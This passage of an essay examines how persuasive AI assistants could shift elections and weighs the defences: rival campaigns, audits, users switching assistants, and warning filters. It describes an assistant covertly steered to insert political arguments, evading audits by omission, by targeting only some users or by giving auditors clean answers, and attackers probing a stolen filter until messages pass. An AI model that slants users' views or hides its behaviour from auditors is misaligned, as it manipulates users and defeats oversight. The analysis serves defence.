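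They also estimated that a month of unskippable YouTube advertisements would reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, or 0.05 points. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in an experiment remains in real life, and used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer, 14%, would give 0.7 points, far more than the chatbot.

Shifts of this size could decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A shift of 0.05 points would have moved about 3,000 votes. A campaign can't know in advance which state will be that close, so it would have to pay for the same effort in many places where it made no difference. The owner of a popular assistant could reach every state at once by changing the assistant.

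The same effects fall far short of total control. If opinion starts evenly divided, a shift of 1 point leaves 49% of people on the other side. Even the full 21-point effect, delivered to every voter on the same day, would leave 29% opposed, and much of it would probably fade within months. The 21-point effect also concerned a policy that few Americans feel strongly about.

An election can turn a small shift in votes into a large amount of power, because a candidate with 50.1% of the vote gets the whole office. Normally the winner has to face the voters again a few years later. The danger is greatest when the winner can prevent that by taking over the courts or the electoral commission, which requires officials who obey. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon considers elected leaders who break the rules a far bigger threat than persuasive AI. But such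 leaders have to win an election first, and persuasive AI can help them do that.

### What pushes back

Rival persuaders are the most obvious obstacle to controlling a society, because much of their effort cancels out, as it does with the rival banks' assistants. Both American parties have begun to use AI, and Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) lists companies on each side that use it to write advertisements, raise money or research opponents. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* argues that cheap chatbots help campaigns that can't afford large staffs. Even candidates who dislike the technology feel pressure to adopt it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who uses chatbots to text voters even though he is "personally pretty against AI."

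Competition also makes a channel less effective as campaigns overuse it. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told Javaid that political texts used to work until campaigns sent too many of them. But rivals can't cancel out an influence unless they can match it, and they may be unable to if they all rent the same company's model or have no access to the assistant that voters consult. On an obscure question, such as an export rule or a safety standard, there may be no organised rival.

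Secret influence is especially vulnerable to exposure. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found in 2026 that a chatbot becomes less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. An auditor can also catch a steered assistant without access to its code. If the assistant inserts its argument into 3.4% of conversations, as the basic-income chatbot did, an auditor who holds 100 ordinary conversations with it has about a 97% chance of seeing the argument at least once (1 − 0.966^100). Recognising the argument as part of a campaign is harder, and would require comparing the assistant's answers with those of other assistants or with its own earlier ones.

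Audits will miss steering by omission, or steering that the assistant applies only to certain users. A company might also recognise the auditors' accounts and give them clean answers. Musulan and colleagues warn that publishing how investigators caught one campaign helps the next avoid detection. Exposing manipulation also works only if people believe the report. Simon worries more that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and the news media will erode trust in all of them. The public might then dismiss a true report of manipulation as another deception.

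The threat of losing users who discover a slant gives an assistant's owner a reason not to slant it, but the threat is credible only if leaving is easy. Velez and colleagues made it easy to join their chatbot by asking each person's previous assistant to write a document describing that person's preferences. Requiring every assistant to provide such a document on request would make it easier to leave a slanted one. But users can't leave if their employer or government has chosen the assistant for them, and many won't want to leave one whose slant they like. Departures can even help a manipulator, because if the sceptics leave, the believers who remain are easier to influence. The assistant has then become the closed camp that Kokotajlo described.

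AI can also help defend against manipulation by checking claims, spotting networks of fake accounts, or warning users that a message is designed to rush them. A warning system has to be very accurate to be useful, because most messages are honest. Suppose one message in 1,000 is manipulative, and the system catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. In 100,000 messages, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999. Only about one warning in twelve will be right, so people will learn to ignore the warnings.

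A defensive AI can also be a target. Kokotajlo pointed out that an attacker who steals a copy of an AI can try millions of inputs on it until one works. A manipulator could test messages this way against a popular filter and send only those that pass. People might then be less careful than they were without the filter, because they would assume that anything it let through was honest.

These four defences protect people much better together than any one would alone, as long as they fail for different reasons. If each had a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail together about once in 600 cases. But one event could disable them all. A government that licensed a single assistant and outlawed the others would remove the rival persuaders, the comparison that auditors rely on, the alternative users could switch to, and the independent AI that might have warned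 them. If the chance of that were 5%, it would be about thirty times as likely as four independent failures. Such a government would already have considerable control before the assistant persuaded anyone.
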